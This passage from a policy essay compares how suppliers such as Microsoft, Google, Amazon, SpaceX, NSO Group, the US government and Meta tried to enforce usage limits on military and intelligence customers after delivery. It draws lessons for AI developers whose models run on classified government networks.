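The British Ministry of Defence sets its AI policy in Joint Service Publication 936. The November 2024 version requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Related ministry doctrine describes meaningful human control through human involvement suited to the context. This sounds a little stricter than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it also leaves open how much human involvement is enough, and the ministry can amend it without a vote in Parliament.

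Britain has gone further on bulk data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, its intelligence services generally need a warrant, approved by a judge, to keep and examine large sets of personal data, mostly about people of no interest to them. This applies however they got the data, including by buying it. A 2024 amendment relaxed the rules for data in which people have little expectation of privacy, and the Act doesn't apply the same rules to ordinary military units. Even so, it shows that a legislature can regulate how data is examined as well as how it is collected.

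The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a police force used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would cover that use. Limits on an army's use come from national law, the law of war and its contract with the supplier.

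## What happened when other suppliers tried to enforce limits after delivery?

AI developers have had little time to enforce usage restrictions on governments, but sellers of cloud storage, satellite internet, spyware and weapons have more experience. The six cases here are ordered roughly by how much control the supplier kept over what it delivered, from a lot to almost none.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

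Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, similar in function to the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and engineers from both sides then built the unit a separate area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from a joint investigation with Local Call and *The Guardian*, reports that the unit's own servers had room for the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects, while Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan deadly air strikes in Gaza.

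Microsoft's terms of service prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians, a limit much like one of the two that Anthropic insisted on. Microsoft was in a far better position than Anthropic to enforce its limit, since the recordings were on its own machines, mostly in the Netherlands. It still didn't act until journalists wrote about the unit.

In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had grown nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Fortune noted that Microsoft took almost three months to acknowledge its role publicly. For its first review, the company interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or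 what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

Developers do face that limitation when a customer controls the deployment, but it doesn't explain why the first review failed, because the recordings were in Microsoft's own cloud. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, offers a better explanation in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*. According to the paper, some Microsoft engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, seemed to understand what it was for. The review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft says it was unaware of any surveillance of civilians.

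This should worry a developer that plans to rely on cleared staff working beside government users, as OpenAI does. These employees see the most of how the model is used, but they may feel closer to the customer than to their head office.

*The Guardian* and its partners published their findings on 6 August 2025. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that nobody had looked at the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The reviewers instead used financial statements, emails and other business records, which supported parts of the press reports by showing how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith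 thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources "had information we could not access".

A supplier can therefore confirm a breach without reading the customer's data, at least once someone has told it where to look. How well this would work for a language model depends on how the customer uses it. According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on the Dutch servers, an amount that would be obvious in billing records. But a unit that uses a model to match purchased location records to home addresses might barely increase its usual charges.

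Microsoft also didn't have to prove its case to a judge before acting. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft told the ministry what it had decided and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. A supplier under US federal contract terms can rarely stop service before a dispute is resolved.

But the surveillance probably didn't stop. *The Guardian*'s sources said that Unit 8200 planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon. The data appears to have left the Netherlands soon after the first article and before Microsoft disabled anything. Straight Arrow News' *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told CNN the decision had not harmed the military's capabilities. Campaigners complained that Microsoft had disabled only a small part of what it sold to the military, according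 to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025).

Microsoft has faced consequences as well. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites reports that Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one ends. The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026, after an internal inquiry into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, including whether it had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. In June the company closed its investigation and promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts. It had already set up a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

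Microsoft's restriction got the company out of a practice it objected to, though about three years late, but it did very little to protect the people under surveillance.

### Google, Amazon and the Nimbus contract

In April 2021 Israel chose Amazon and Google to supply cloud services to its public sector and military, in a $1.2 billion project called Nimbus. *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* (Orbach, 2021) reports that they beat Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Google and Amazon run the data centres, so they could presumably cut off a customer as easily as Microsoft did, but the contract reportedly forbids it.

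The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* republishes a second joint investigation by the same three outlets, from October 2025. It draws on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a final version of the contract. The contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service. If they do, they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials had worried that employees or shareholders might pressure a company into dropping a customer that was damaging its reputation. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, adds that the companies also can't deny their services to particular parts of the government, so they can't do what Microsoft did to Unit 8200.

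According to the finance ministry's analysis, the government may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is very close to an all-lawful-uses clause, except that the customer's legislature is foreign to the supplier.

Google knew all this before it signed. In December 2020 one of its lawyers warned executives that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government" (The Intercept, *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*, 2024). The lawyer added that the government could change the contract on its own and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if the government broke the rules on permitted use. According to an internal risk report from early 2021, obtained by The Intercept (2025), Google would have "very limited visibility"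 into how Israel used its services. A consultancy hired by Google recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. A later report noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, and that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the government's favour.

Google maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. But according to the Israeli government's published overview of the contract, only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies, and the finance ministry won't release that version. It might contain a limit that Google could enforce, though a finance ministry lawyer, asked in 2021 whether the companies could ever end the service, replied that "the answer is no".

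No public record shows that either company has tried to enforce a limit under Nimbus. In November 2026 the Turkish-language site Perspektif summarised a new *Guardian* investigation. According to the summary, *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026), documents show that the Israeli army moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition. A year earlier, Amazon had said it doesn't have "visibility" into its customers' workloads.

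Nimbus does not fit the threshold argument well, which places the loss of control at integration. Google and Amazon gave up control when they signed the contract, before Israel had moved any data, and they still have the technical means to stop the service. The case also shows why early bargaining may not help a supplier. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept these terms, so Israel used the competition between suppliers to remove the limits in advance.

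### SpaceX and Ukraine

SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on it. Starlink's standard terms say the company doesn't intend the service for use in weapons. SpaceX accepted soldiers using it to communicate but objected to Ukraine using it to steer armed drones.

A Starlink terminal is useless without the satellites, which SpaceX runs. The company can see roughly where each terminal is and decide where the service works. SpaceX therefore has more control over equipment in a war zone than Anthropic has over a model on a network in Virginia.

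In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink connection and failed. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the service off near the coast. Musk replied that it had never been on there. He said he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Isaacson accepted the correction. If Musk's account is right, SpaceX learned about the prohibited use because the customer had to ask it to activate the service.

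Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown later that September in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. According to the report, at least 100 terminals went offline and an attempt to encircle a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said publicly that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones, but she didn't describe them. One plausible method is to block terminals that move faster than a ground vehicle, which wouldn't require SpaceX to read any traffic. But this would also block a terminal on an ambulance helicopter, and a drone operator could still send commands through a stationary terminal in a trench.

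Ukraine kept using Starlink because no other satellite network offered comparable speed and coverage with cheap portable terminals. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, and SpaceX now also sells a government version called Starshield. According to Isaacson, these arrangements let the US government, rather than SpaceX, determine how the military could use the service, which Musk seems to have welcomed.

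SpaceX had more success with a limit on which terminals could connect. Russian forces had obtained smuggled terminals and begun mounting them on attack drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government started allowing only registered terminals to connect in Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials said the Russian ones stopped working. Checking whether a terminal is registered is much easier than checking what someone is using it for.

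The Ukrainian case is the clearest example of a supplier stopping a military use after delivery, and it shows why the Pentagon fears such interference. If Reuters is right, soldiers lost their communications during an offensive because of one executive's judgment about escalation. Pete Hegseth's complaint about a veto over military operations fits SpaceX in 2022 much better than it fits Anthropic.

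### NSO Group and Pegasus

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus to governments. Once Pegasus is on a phone, its operator can read messages, track the phone's location and turn on the microphone. NSO's contracts allow customers to use it only against terrorism and serious crime, and each export needs a licence from the Israeli defence ministry.

NSO has long said that it can't watch its customers' operations but can investigate afterwards. Customers must hand over their logs if NSO asks for them, and NSO can disconnect a customer that refuses or has broken the rules. In June 2021 NSO said it had stopped working with five customers since 2016 because of misuse, giving up more than $100 million in revenue. According to court filings that became public in November 2024, it had disconnected ten customers.

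NSO can carry out this threat because Pegasus stops being useful without maintenance. It gets into phones through flaws in software made by Apple, WhatsApp and others. When they fix those flaws, NSO has to supply a new way in. An old copy of a language model doesn't depend on such flaws, so other companies' fixes can't stop it from working.

In the best-documented case, an English court concluded that people acting for the ruler of Dubai had probably used NSO's Pegasus spyware against his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during a custody dispute. In August 2020 NSO warned her side through its adviser, the lawyer Cherie Blair. At about the same time, a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies spyware, independently traced the hacking and raised the alarm. NSO told the court it had ended the customer's contract. This is some evidence that NSO's investigations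 work, although the misuse came out in a case involving a family with some of the best legal representation in the world.

Outsiders usually discovered misuse before the supplier did. In 2019 WhatsApp found that attackers had used NSO's Pegasus spyware to target about 1,400 WhatsApp users. In December 2021 Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's tools to hack the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees. NSO said it had cut off the relevant customers after Reuters inquired. NSO had built Pegasus so that it couldn't target phones with American numbers, but these employees worked in Uganda or on matters related to it and used foreign numbers, which the block didn't cover.

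A state can also push a supplier to restore access. *The New York Times* reported that NSO cut off Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, but resumed the relationship the following year with the Israeli government's encouragement.

WhatsApp's lawsuit cast doubt on how far removed NSO was from its customers' operations. According to testimony in the case, a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest of the installation. In December 2024 a federal judge in California found NSO liable for hacking, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The United States had already restricted exports to the company in November 2021. The strongest penalties therefore came from outside the contract and fell on the supplier,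 and the governments that had chosen the targets weren't defendants in the lawsuit.

A customer that loses access to Pegasus can buy other spyware. In 2021 Citizen Lab found Pegasus and a rival product, Predator, running at the same time on an Egyptian opposition politician's phone, and concluded that two different governments were operating them.

### When the supplier is a state

The United States generally allows foreign governments to use the weapons it exports only for purposes such as self-defence and internal security, and they need permission to pass the weapons on. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks compliance for weapons that American companies sell directly. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme does the same for weapons that foreign governments obtain through the US government.

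Under these arrangements the buyer agrees to inspections, an advantage that AI developers typically lack. In most Blue Lantern checks, embassy staff either check whether the buyer and its middlemen are genuine or visit after delivery to confirm that the goods arrived. They do a few hundred checks a year, while licence applications number in the tens of thousands. Under Golden Sentry, officials regularly count the most sensitive items, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, by serial number and check that the storerooms are secure.

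But these checks establish who has a weapon and reveal much less about how it is used. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has criticised this more than once. In June 2022 it reported that the Pentagon had administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2015, much of it while the two countries were fighting in Yemen. Despite reports of air strikes on civilians, the State Department couldn't show that it had investigated any allegation that either country had used American equipment in ways the agreements didn't permit.

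The Pentagon provided Guatemala with jeeps to fight drug smuggling, and in 2018 Guatemalan forces used them to intimidate US embassy officials in the capital. The United States responded by halting transfers to the units involved. In a November 2022 report on Central America, GAO found that the Pentagon had no policy for recording or evaluating allegations of such misuse. It recommended that the Pentagon determine whether Golden Sentry could give reasonable assurance that buyers used equipment only as intended.

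The same approach worked for a while on a far more valuable customer. Israel had agreed to limit its use of American cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. After Israel used them in populated parts of Lebanon in 1982, President Reagan suspended further deliveries, and the ban lasted six years. Israel kept the bombs it already had. In 2006 it used cluster weapons in Lebanon again, many of them American. The State Department told Congress the following January that Israel had probably broken its agreements, but the United States imposed no comparable ban.

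A developer with a model on a classified network is in much the same position as an arms exporter, but with less oversight, since Anthropic has no right to visit and count copies of Claude Gov. The United States, as an arms exporter, is a superpower with many other ways to put pressure on a buyer, yet it rarely penalises misuse by an ally. Its officials often know enough to act but hesitate because they value the relationship, and a commercial supplier with one very large government customer has a similar reason to hesitate.

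### Meta and the Chinese army's researchers

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. The licence for Llama 2, from July 2023, prohibited military uses, espionage and work on weapons. Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke the rules, and they then had to delete their copies.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. They called the result ChatBIT and described it as a tool for intelligence work and operational decisions. It is unclear whether the army ever put it into service. The breach became public only because the researchers had named Llama in a published paper, which an outside analyst and then Reuters read.

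Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. But it had no account to close or update to withhold, and a lawsuit in California would not have stopped a military academy in Beijing. The company also played down the report, calling the role of one outdated American model irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. This was self-serving but partly true, since Chinese developers were already publishing strong models.

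Three days later, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama for military purposes, as an exception to its rule. The restriction probably mattered more to those agencies and contractors than to the Chinese army, because American defence contractors can be sued and have lawyers who read licences.

### Service, discovery and alternatives

| Supplier and user | What the supplier still controlled | How the use came to light | What the supplier did | What followed |
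|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | The servers | Journalists with inside sources | Disabled some services | The data reportedly moved to Amazon |
| Google and Amazon, Israel | The servers, but reportedly no right to suspend | Leaks to journalists | Nothing publicly known | The service continues |
| SpaceX, Ukraine | The satellite network | Ukraine's own request, in one case | Refused coverage, limited drone use | The Pentagon took over the terms |
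| NSO, various governments | Updates and the power to disconnect | Mostly researchers, WhatsApp and the press | Disconnected about ten customers | Rival spyware was available |
| United States, arms buyers | Inspections and future deliveries | Press reports and embassies | Sometimes halted deliveries | Buyers kept what they had |
| Meta, Chinese military researchers | Nothing practical | The researchers' own paper | Called the use unauthorised | Existing copies kept working |

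Microsoft, SpaceX and NSO each stopped a prohibited use after delivery, contrary to the threshold argument. Each was still providing something the customer needed every day or every few months, and could end it without going to court. Meta could do nothing, which is consistent with that argument. The United States could withhold the next shipment of cluster bombs but couldn't stop the use of those already delivered. Providing an ongoing service isn't enough, though, because Google and Amazon do so but reportedly signed away the right to interrupt it.

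These cases support the argument's first premise, that the supplier can't see what the customer does, better than they support its second. Microsoft owned the servers but learned what was on them from a newspaper, partly because it had promised not to look. SpaceX is the main exception, though it could see only where a terminal was, not why someone was using it. Journalists and researchers had sources, victims with infected phones, or a published paper to work from. On a classified network in the United States, there may be none of these. If an agency runs people's location records through a model, for example, that leaves nothing on their phones for Citizen Lab to find.

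Whether the practice stopped depended mostly on whether the customer had a good alternative. Unit 8200 could turn to Amazon, and governments that lost Pegasus could turn to Predator. Ukraine had nothing as good as Starlink, so SpaceX's limits had real effects on the battlefield. In February 2026 the Pentagon's position was closer to Ukraine's, but by the autumn it had approved several rivals to Claude, which put it closer to Unit 8200's.

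These cases were selected, not sampled, which probably distorts how breaches seem to come to light. Breaches that a supplier notices and settles privately with the customer go unreported, so outside discovery may look more important than it is. Undiscovered breaches are also missing, and classified uses are likely to be overrepresented among them. None of the six cases involves both a US agency and a language model, and three involve Israel, whose government had unusually strong reasons to expect foreign suppliers to come under pressure to leave.
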